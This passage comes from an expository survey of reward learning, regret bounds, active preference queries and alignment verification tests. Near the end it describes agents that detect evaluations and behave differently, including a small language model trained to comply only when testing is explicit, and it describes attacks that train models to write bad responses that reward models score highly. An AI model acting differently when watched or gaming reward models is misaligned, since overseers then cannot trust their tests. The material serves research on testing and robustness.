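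Finding the exact maximum is a non-convex problem, so Wilde and colleagues search a sample of weight vectors, 200 of them in the driving tasks. The worst case is the largest probability-weighted regret between any two sampled vectors on a single task. A disastrous but improbable vector can easily rank below a more probable one. In the end, the robot follows the best path for the average weights, which need not be the minimax-regret path. Wilde and colleagues call the method a greedy heuristic and do not prove a bound on the remaining regret.

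They compared it with an entropy-based rule on three tasks, with simulated users and ten questions per run. They measured error as the extra cost of the robot's path, as a share of the best path's cost. For the driving tasks, they used the corresponding loss of reward.

| Task | Maximum-regret questions | Entropy-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | about equal | about equal |
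| Driving, more features | median error close to 0 after 8 questions | median about 0.05 after 10, upper quartile up to 0.2 |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | nearly all runs at 0 after 5 questions, mean about 0.05 | median 0 after 8 questions, mean about 0.15 |

On the mobile-robot task, both rules estimated the weights equally badly, but the maximum-regret questions led to the best path much sooner. In the first driving task, these questions were also easier to answer because the two paths differed more in cost. The simulated user answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the entropy-based questions. The experiments included no random questions, so they do not show how much either rule improves on choosing pairs at random.

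Low regret on one task may not carry over to another. In the first driving task, error in the training scenario correlated at 0.92 with error in new scenarios, but for the mobile robot there was no correlation. Except for the travel-time weight, each of the robot's weights concerned a single marked area of the site, and a path between one start and goal reveals little about the areas between a different start and goal.

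### A quantile instead of the worst case

A bound over all possible reward functions may depend on one that nobody would consider plausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a driving simulator. They used a program to rate several policies based on one demonstration of safe driving, including a policy that drove safely but favored the right-hand lane and another that deliberately hit other cars.

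A worst-case bound on the loss was 5.51 for the safe policy and 4.11 for the one that hit cars. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the safe policy used the lanes very differently from the demonstration, and the worst case includes a person who cares only about lanes. Brown and Niekum's bound, which depends on how well each reward function explains the demonstrated actions, was 0.85 for the safe policy and 2.44 for the other.

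To bound a policy's regret, researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstrations. They update it with the demonstrations to get a posterior and draw a large sample of reward functions from it. They calculate the policy's regret under each one, sort the results and take a high quantile, with a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, the 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile is the 961st smallest regret.

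Such bounds are far tighter than older guarantees that use no prior. In 200 random gridworlds, the average bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of cases. An older bound averaged 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, and would have taken 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

However, the bound depends on the prior. Suppose the delivery robot has demonstrations only from dry towns and plans to cross the frozen bridge. If the prior gives k = −10 a probability of 4% and k = 0 the rest, the 95% quantile of the regret is 0. With 6% instead of 4%, it is 14 points. The demonstrations contain no ice, so they cannot correct either prior. The quantile also does not depend on how large the regret is beyond it. If the prior gave the 4% to k = −100 instead, the regret in that case would be 194 points, but the bound would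 still be 0.

Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left other priors to future work. The bound also depends on the demonstrator's assumed reliability. When a fifth of the demonstrated steps were random and the assumed reliability was too high, the bound was often below the true regret.

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the quantile to choose questions. Their program computes the 95% quantile of the regret from each starting state, asks the person what to do in the state where it is highest, and stops when the highest value falls below a threshold. The program finds the worst starting state, but for each state it excludes the 5% of the posterior with the highest regret.

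They compared this quantile rule with one that queries the state where the best action is most uncertain. In one small gridworld, both rules first picked a state in the right-hand column, next to a blue area. The uncertainty rule then picked another state beside the blue area, although the agent could not avoid blue from anywhere in that column. The quantile rule next picked a state beside a yellow area, where the answer could change the agent's regret.

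The quantile rule's advantage over random questions depended on how rare the informative states were. In a gridworld with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the largest actual regret below 0.01. In another experiment, the person criticised the robot's own runs, and varied features covered the whole grid. Almost any starting state was then informative, so the advantage was small. A method based on information gain learned more per question in that experiment, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the quantile rule.

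### Preference data for language models

For language models, the questions are usually pairs of responses to a prompt, and the tester chooses which pairs people label. Most of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers a language model computes internally for a response. If z is the first response's features minus the second's, and θ is the vector of weights, then the first response's reward is higher by zᵀθ, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that people choose it.

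This assumption avoids a problem from the work of Fluri and colleagues, who could put a large error on a few rare responses in their proof without changing any others. With only d weights, an error on one response generally changes the predictions for others that share its features. This protection fails if the true reward is not a weighted sum of these features, or if a harmful response has a feature that never varies in the labelled pairs.

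Classical experimental design has several criteria for choosing pairs. Labelling a pair adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response and z is the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix measures how precisely the labels determine the reward parameters θ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.01 when 99% of them agree, so a useful pair has very different features but similar rewards. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where θ probably lies. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool.

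Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They applied the designs to the last layer of a neural reward model and used labels from another reward model instead of people. D-optimal design and a version that takes past labels into account gave the best and most stable results. Labeling in smaller batches and retraining more often improved the results further. They measured average ranking quality and the quality of the best of 500 responses, but did not bound regret.

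Other groups have proved such bounds. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe results by Mehta and colleagues from 2023 and Das and colleagues from 2025, who limit the suboptimality

max over prompts x of [reward of the best response to x − reward of the response chosen].

Regret is measured against the best response available to the method, and the worst case is the prompt in a given set with the largest regret. Typical bounds are proportional to d/√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. For ten features, ignoring constants, a bound of 0.1 takes 10,000 labels and a bound of 0.01 takes a million. The rate is the same for easy and hard problems, because the proofs must hold even for the hardest reward function of the assumed form.

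Zhao and Jun's guarantee depends on the specific problem. They start with a fixed pool of response pairs that contains no exact ties and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The guarantee therefore covers the worst case over pairs in the pool, but does not extend to responses outside it.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the pairs with nearly equal rewards. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the reward difference of each pair. If an interval lies entirely above or below zero, that pair's ranking is settled, however wide the interval is. The algorithm labels the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

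The analysis includes a case with d unrelated pairs, where the reward difference is 1 in all but one pair and ε in the last. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The new algorithm stops labelling the clear pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new algorithm needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random selection would also spread its labels evenly, so it would do about as badly as the first rule.

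For their more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun also compare the main term of the label count with a lower bound that applies to every method. If no reward difference exceeds 2 points, the main term is within a factor of about 1.2 of the bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If differences can reach 5 points, the factor is about 19. The algorithm must label all its chosen pairs a second time at the end, because the proof requires a final dataset that does not depend on earlier answers.

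Correct ranking is a stricter goal than low regret. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie, where a mistake loses only 0.1 points. With ε = 0.01, preventing a loss of 0.01 points would take about 10,000 labels on the near-tie. A tester who accepts a regret of 0.1 could stop after settling the clear pairs. Zhao and Jun object that suboptimality measures only the choice of top response. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first may still misorder the second and third, and it should be able to rank those too.

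### Comparisons with random selection

Uncertainty sampling, a simple and popular rule, selects the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference for labeling. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, Zhao and Jun found that it settled significantly fewer rankings than random selection. The 40 hardest pairs differed in nearly the same direction, so uncertainty sampling collected many labels about that direction and few about other directions. Zhao and Jun's own method settled the most rankings at both about 10,000 and about 20,000 labels.

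On real preference data about helpful and harmless responses, Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm gave more accurate reward models than five other rules, including random selection. Its reward models also scored better than those from all five rules when used to pick the best of eight responses, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

With neural reward models, the result depends on both the rule for selecting questions and the method of estimating uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five such methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. Choosing the questions on which sampled reward models disagreed most and choosing those with the most unpredictable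 answers each did worse than random selection with at least one method.

These comparisons measured how well the reward models predicted held-out answers. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the reward models that had learned from chosen questions. The policies performed about equally well, even though the reward models differed in accuracy. They did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

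## Short tests that verify alignment with a known reward function

Reward learning tries to infer preferences that nobody has written down, but sometimes a tester already knows the true reward function, or has an estimate she trusts. She then needs to check whether a robot that someone else built will act well by it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to a driving test. The tester writes a short list of questions once and can give it to any robot.

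The test can be short because the tester already knows the true reward function. If the true k, the delivery robot's reward per minute on ice, is −10, she only has to check that the robot's own value of k leads to the same routes, and two well-chosen bridges can be enough for that.

### What passing a test should mean

Brown and colleagues call a policy π ε-value aligned in an environment if its regret is at most ε from every state:

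V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for all s.

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s under the true reward function, and V^π(s) is the return π collects from s. With ε = 0, the alignment is exact. A robot that does well from the depot but badly from a corner it rarely visits is not aligned under this definition.

A false positive is a misaligned robot that passes the test, and a false negative is an aligned robot that fails it. The aim is the smallest set of questions that keeps the probability of each error below a chosen limit for every policy the test is meant to handle. A low error rate over a random sample of robots would not be enough, because a rare kind of misaligned robot might pass every time.

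### One inequality for each wrong action

Suppose that the person's reward function and the robot's are weighted sums of the same d features, with weights w for the person and w′ for the robot. Suppose also that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that maximise its own expected return. Let Φ(s, a) be the vector of expected discounted feature totals when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the person's optimal policy. The expected return is then w · Φ(s, a) under the person's reward function and w′ · Φ(s, a) under the robot's.

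In each state, the tester pairs every optimal action a with every suboptimal action b and writes down

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

If w′ satisfies all these inequalities, departing from the person's policy for a single wrong action lowers the robot's own return. By a standard theorem, a policy that no one-step change can improve is optimal, so the person's policy is optimal under w′. Since the inequalities are strict, every wrong action is worse than the right ones under w′, so a rational robot never takes one and has zero regret from every state. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy the inequalities the aligned reward polytope.

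The inequalities have to be strict to rule out reward functions such as one that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that function, including the person's, so it would pass a test that allowed ties, but a robot with this function might do anything.

For the delivery robot, suppose that w′ counts −1 per minute, like the true function, and that only its value k′ for ice is in doubt. The town has three frozen bridges, each with two minutes on ice:

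| Minutes saved by the bridge | Better route when k = −10 | Inequality for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | road | k′ < −3 |
| 10 | road | k′ < −5 |
| 30 | bridge | k′ > −15 |

The first inequality is redundant because any k′ below −5 is also below −3. A robot with k′ between −15 and −5 chooses correctly at all three bridges, so the test doesn't need to determine k′ more precisely.

With more features, the tester can find redundant inequalities by linear programming. She removes one inequality and searches the region defined by the others for weights that would violate it. If none exist, the inequality is redundant and she leaves it out. This preparation takes the most computation, but she does it only once. The alternative is to compute every new robot's optimal policy and evaluate it under the true reward function.

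Passing this test proves alignment, but an aligned robot can still fail it. If the person is indifferent between two routes, the inequalities require the robot to rank both above every worse route. A robot that ranks one of them first and the other last fails the test, although it would never take a bad route.

### Two comparisons on an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the test on a small grid representing an island. The goal is worth 50 points, each land square −1 and each water square −50. After the tester removes the redundant inequalities, two trajectory comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot on this map. The first checks that the robot prefers moving to the goal over visiting more land, and the second checks that it prefers visiting land over water.

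Consider a robot that learned its reward function from walks on dry land. It has the right weights for the goal and for land, but its weight for water is 0.

| | Goal | Land | Water | Goal preferred to more land | Land preferred to water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | −1 | −50 | yes | yes |
| Robot | 50 | −1 | 0 | yes | no |

The robot passes the first comparison and fails the second. Each time it replaces a square of land with a square of water, it gains 1 point under its own reward function and loses 49 under the person's.

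The result holds only for this map. A robot with a weight of −2 for water prefers a square of land to a square of water, but it would cross one square of water to avoid three squares of land. On a map with such shortcuts, the tester needs a stricter comparison. If she has a finite list of maps in advance, she can combine the inequalities from all of them into one test.

### How many questions the test needs

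The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. Brown and colleagues consider four kinds of question. In the table, d is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

| What each question reveals | Questions needed | With d = 10 and m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All the reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward of one state | at most d | 10 |
| The robot's value for one state or action | at most d(m + 1) | 50 |
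| A preference between two trajectories | logarithmic in the accuracy, for random pairs | – |

The counts for rewards and values come from solving for the weights. Ten states with linearly independent features give ten equations for ten unknown weights. If the robot reports only values, the tester first recovers each reward from

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[V′(s′)],

where Q′ is the robot's value for taking action a in state s and V′ is its value for the state that follows. This takes one question about the action and up to m about the possible next states.

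Each preference gives only one inequality on the weights, so the tester looks for comparisons whose correct answers together confine w′ to the safe region. Randomly generated comparisons shrink the remaining region exponentially, which is why the number needed grows logarithmically with the desired precision, but they may only approximate the safe region.

### Questions about actions

Many robots can report neither rewards nor preferences, so the tester can only put such a robot in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of these observations can certify exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about the policy. Even a policy that acts at random has some chance of choosing correctly in every test.

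More trials reduce the probability of a false positive but never bring it to zero. If the tester could read the robot's action probabilities in every state, she could verify its alignment exactly in a finite environment.

Brown and colleagues therefore tried three heuristics for choosing the states in which to observe an action. One uses critical states, where the best action is worth more than the average action by at least a threshold t. This idea comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), whose user studies suggested that showing people a robot's critical states helps them judge whether to trust it. The paper leaves open whether to trust a policy that performs well in training but has the wrong critical states, though its authors suspect such a policy would fail in new situations.

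Another heuristic adapts an algorithm from machine teaching, which looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a learner a given reward function. The tester hides the actions in these demonstrations and asks the robot to supply them. The remaining heuristic keeps the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities and observes one action in each.

On the island, the inequality heuristic needed only two states. The teaching heuristic tested every state along an informative path near the water, including some unnecessary ones, and the critical-state heuristic produced many redundant questions.

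Brown and colleagues also compared the methods on random grids, testing 50 robots that each had a random reward function. Reading the weights and asking for preferences both gave perfect accuracy. Among the heuristics, the teaching method was the most accurate, with occasional false positives. The inequality method asked fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state method needed the most questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complex.

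### Two environments that cover all the others

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two specially built ones to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward function. The proof does not require linear features.

If a robot's reward for every state is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the true reward, its regret is at most ε in any environment. The tester therefore needs to rescale both reward functions so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, then check that the robot's reward for every state is within this distance of the true one.

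In both environments, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. The worst and best states themselves have no exit. For a state with true reward r, the tester sets

α = r − ε(1 − γ)/2 in the first environment and
α = r + ε(1 − γ)/2 in the second,

and cuts off any value below 0 or above 1. An aligned robot should stay everywhere in the first environment and gamble everywhere in the second.

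With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.01. For a state worth 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.69 in the first environment and 0.71 in the second. A robot that values the state at 0.7 passes because it stays in the first environment and gambles in the second, while a robot that values it at 0.6 fails because it gambles in the first. If a robot passes the test for every state, each of its rewards is within 0.01 of the true one.

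Using the same kind of gamble, Amin and Singh needed about 20 environments to learn the rewards of 100 states to this accuracy. A learner has to search for each reward, so the number of environments grows logarithmically, whereas the tester only checks both sides of a value she already knows.

Each of the two queries, however, reveals an entire policy. With 100 states, the robot makes 98 relevant choices in each environment, or 196 in total. If the tester can observe only one choice at a time, the number of observations grows in proportion to the number of states. Learning from 20 complete policies takes about 2,000 choices, so verification still requires fewer, but the advantage is a factor of ten rather than the difference between a constant and a logarithm.

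The test is also stricter than the definition of alignment. In the example, a robot that is wrong by 0.015 about a single state fails, although its regret cannot exceed 0.15. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it does not apply to a robot that is indifferent between all states. Such a robot might pass the test by luck and then behave arbitrarily in other situations.

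### Comparisons for driving

Testers cannot stage these gambles on a real road, but they can calculate on paper which option a reward function scores higher. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) did this for nine published reward functions that researchers had designed by hand to train driving agents. For each function, it compared the return from crashing halfway to the destination with the return from staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

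The paper then asked what risk of a crash would make each function indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The function is indifferent when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

where p is the probability of completing the trip. This gives p = 5/6, or one crash for every five completed trips. By this measure, none of the nine published functions required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious of them would accept 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.) These checks needed no training runs, only someone who thought of comparing a crash with a parked car.

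Brown and colleagues automated the choice of comparisons for a simulated driving task in which a person's reward function is not written down. The person first compares trajectories chosen for their information gain, and the program estimates the reward weights from the answers. It then discards duplicates, redundant questions and questions where the estimated difference in value is below ε. The remaining questions form the test, and a robot passes if it gives the same answers as the person.

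With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly. One of these tests contained only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. However, the experiment counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a pool of more than 1,000 comparisons, after removing those with small differences. The perfect score therefore means that six answers predicted the answers to the rest of the pool, but it does not measure regret.

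In a pilot study with real human answers, the test was at most 72% accurate on a set of reward functions intended to be about half aligned. Brown and colleagues supplied the answers themselves. They labelled a reward function as aligned if its optimal trajectory looked reasonable, which they call unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. The 72% could reflect errors in the answers, in these labels or in the test. Accuracy peaked at an ε of about 1. With a smaller ε, the test rejected too many aligned functions, and with a larger one, too few questions remained to catch the misaligned ones.

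### Graded scores and stopping rules

A test that only passes or fails a robot is of little help to an engineer who is choosing between several imperfect reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, also object that alignment defined by optimal policies ignores how a reward function ranks the mediocre behaviour of an agent that is still learning. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return. Without ties, it equals

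(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

so it runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient raised the rate at which they picked reward functions that produced good policies by 41%.

The coefficient does not bound regret. A reward function that orders nine out of ten pairs correctly scores 0.8, whether the tenth pair concerns a slightly rough ride or a crash. A STARC distance bounds regret, but the tester needs full access to both reward functions to compute it. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance that gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

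A robot that learns from demonstrations can also test whether it has seen enough of them. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use Brown and Niekum's quantile bound on regret, scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the bound falls below a threshold.

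Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with a held-out test, in which the robot periodically sets aside a demonstration and stops once its policy matches all those set aside. In two simulated environments with discrete states, their rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations, and the two rules did not differ significantly in how accurately they recognised a good policy. The held-out rule uses up demonstrations that the robot could have learned from, and it requires an exact match even where a different action would be almost as good.

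In a study with 11 people, the quantile rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of a gridworld's states, compared with 64% for the held-out rule. Participants' ratings of the resulting policies did not differ significantly between the two rules. Participants made mistakes in 14% of their gridworld demonstrations. In separate simulations, the quantile rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Like the bound, the rule depends on the prior.

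### Shared features and rational robots

The short tests depend on the robot and the tester using the same features. Suppose a delivery robot has also learned a bonus for driving past shop windows, a feature missing from the tester's list. It could have the right weights for minutes, crowds and ice and still take long detours past shops. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be complex outputs of a neural network, that some robots can detect when a person's input does not fit their features, and that an approximate set of features may still give a useful test. The last point is plausible, but a test with approximate features no longer proves alignment.

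Checking a linear reward function against the polytope takes only a few multiplications, but verification can become much harder without linear features. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such network.

The tester can predict a robot's behaviour everywhere from a few answers because the tests assume that the robot is rational. A robot with the right reward function but a poor planner would pass a test of its weights and still drive onto the ice by mistake. Setting ε above zero allows for small planning errors, but the tester then has to know how large they can be. The tests also assume that the robot answers using the same reward function that controls its actions.

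### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that finite behavioural tests cannot identify whether such an agent is aligned. Two agents can give identical answers whenever the signs are present and different answers when they are absent, so adding more questions that contain the signs does not help tell them apart. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when a prompt made the evaluation explicit, but less reliably when the prompt only implied it.

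Current language models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were evaluations. The models ranked a random test transcript above a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this ability may come from recognizing benchmark formats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model reached only 62% once the experiment controlled for format.

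The evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed their answers little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

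A frozen reward model avoids much of this problem. The tester can query it directly, it returns the same score for the same input, and it takes no later actions that depend on passing the test. But its scores may depend on the format or length of a response, which can differ between test questions and real use. The tester should therefore give it inputs in the form it will receive when it is used for training, including the unusual ones an optimiser is likely to produce.

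## Searching for cases where the reward function fails

A tester can verify a robot with a few questions if she knows the true reward function and shares a short list of features with the robot. Engineers who fit a neural reward model to human comparisons have neither, and no theorem establishes which cases are enough. One view is that they should test the cases where failure seems most likely. Random tests seldom find rare failures, so even a rough prediction of where those failures occur can make testing much more effective.

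### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this idea to agents in two simulators. One drives a racing car and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a humanoid and fails if the humanoid falls. The tester chooses the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose, and runs the agent to see whether it fails.

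A neural network could learn to predict failures from the starting conditions, but a well-trained agent provides too few examples. After nearly 300,000 training runs, the humanoid typically failed only once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on runs from the agent's own training, when earlier versions failed more often. They also gave the predictor each run's stage of training, so it could adjust its predictions for the finished agent.

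To find a failure, their program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. It repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. The table gives the median number of runs this took over five agents. It also gives the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

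| | Find a failure, random | Find a failure, predictor | Estimate the rate, random | Estimate the rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the time needed to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Estimating the failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure, because the sample has to include all kinds of failure. The program picks starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted failure probability, then corrects the estimate with importance weights. A starting condition with a predicted 4% chance of failure is therefore twice as likely to be picked as an equally common one with a 1% chance.

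Better estimates also help an engineer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. Random tests found no failures in 36 of them, so they could not rank those 36. Using the predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random tests would select. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so picking the latest version would not have worked well either.

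The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. If the chance of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent, for example, weak agents reveal which starts are difficult, and the search works even if the predictor is wrong about how weak the finished agent is. If training removes the old failures and introduces new ones, the predictor directs the search to the wrong starts. The estimated failure rate will then often be too low, because the few runs are unlikely to include the new failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They state that adversarial testing of this kind does not provide guarantees.

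These crashes and falls were failures of agents and don't show that a reward function was wrong. A humanoid can fall over even though its reward function correctly penalises falling. A delivery robot can cross a frozen bridge without mishap and still do something the townspeople did not want. The simulator also recognised each crash or fall without a person's judgement.

### Environments where a designer's reward function may fail

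When engineers write a reward function by hand, they usually try it in a few environments, find one where the robot behaves badly, and revise the function. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program that speeds this up by proposing the next environment to try. The program treats the designer's current reward function as evidence about the true one, and assumes only that the current function works fairly well in the environments she has considered.

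Let w be the true reward weights and w̃ the weights the designer writes for a set of environments. The program assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those environments),

where a larger β means a more careful designer. Under this model, a designer who writes k = 0 for dry towns gives the program no evidence about k, the delivery robot's reward per minute on ice. At the frozen bridge, if the true k is −10, the road is worth 14 points more than the bridge. The model then makes a reward function that leads to the road e^(14β) times as likely as one that leads over the bridge, or about four times for β = 0.1.

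Bayes' rule turns this model into a probability distribution over the true weights. The program represents the distribution with 500 sampled weight vectors, draws 64 candidate environments at random, and proposes the one with the highest expected information gain. An environment where every sampled vector produces the same behaviour would provide no information, so the program does not choose it. The designer then writes a reward function for the new environment, or one that works in all the environments so far.

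He and Dragan tested this in a simulator where a car has to merge into the left lane of a motorway, past two other cars and two traffic cones. They used a simulated designer whose true weights they knew. The proposed environments led to lower regret in new environments than either random environments or those with the cars and cones closest to the robot. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05), whichever way the designer wrote the reward function. In one case, the robot crashed on a fairly empty road with two cars.

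Relative to average regret in deployment, regret was higher in the environments the program proposed than in those the other two rules picked, even though the program does not look for failures directly. This is plausibly because the designer has already fixed the behaviour in familiar environments, so the remaining candidates disagree mostly where the current function is untested. Picking scenes that look hard is different, because the crowded scenes were often repetitive and earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

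Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution also designed reward functions for the car, in four rounds for each method. Nobody knew the true weights here, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and speeding. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the failures the experts rated as most serious, including near misses, broke none of the seven rules, so a search that only counted violations would have missed them.

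He and Dragan acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that the program will find such cases. The program also needs a large collection of possible environments to choose from, and they warn that a robot may fail unexpectedly in environments very different from those in the collection.

### Hypothetical behaviour for people to judge

A program can also invent the behaviour it asks about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then uses this model to construct trajectories that no agent has carried out. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The program repeats this with four kinds of trajectory:

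| Trajectory | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Greatest disagreement among the networks | obtain labels likely to change the predictions |
| Highest predicted reward | expose behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Lowest predicted reward | check what the model treats as unsafe and add examples of it |
| Least similar to earlier examples | cover behaviour that the uncertainty estimates miss |

Trajectories with the highest predicted reward are the closest to what an optimiser will do with the reward model. If the delivery robot has learned k = 0, one such trajectory could be a shortcut across a frozen lake, which a person can reject before any robot tries it.

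In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started on the trap's side of the map. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

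Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that ordinary training would miss the trap. Learning was faster with ReQueST than with questions about random positions anywhere on the map, but the random questions also covered the trap. Much of the advantage in this task therefore came from being able to ask about places the agent did not reach. In a car-racing game, ReQueST also clearly outperformed random samples from the learned model.

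The program also has to balance how informative a trajectory is against how realistic it is. Unrealistic trajectories were essential in the trap task because the program had to ask about positions that the agent could not reach in training. In the racing game, realistic ones worked best. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the results do not show how well real people judge strange behaviour. The learned model of the environment also limits the search, because it is unlikely to generate things missing from its training data, such as a frozen bridge if it was trained without examples of ice. In a task with handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues tested on digits that were absent from the training environment, but the model that generated the images had been trained on all ten digits, so the task did not test this limit.

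### Attacks on reward models

For language models, the search has to produce text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. Human judgement of every attempt would be too expensive, so a second reward model stands in for it. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker receives

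R₁ − λR₂

whenever R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a penalty otherwise. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, which favors responses that the second model rates very low over ones that both models like. With equal weights, the success rate in one experiment fell from 93% to 16%.

Greater disagreement between reward models went with lower quality among the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70), but disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). A tester can therefore use large disagreements to find failures, but can learn little from small ones.

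Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the target model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one, but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
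| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

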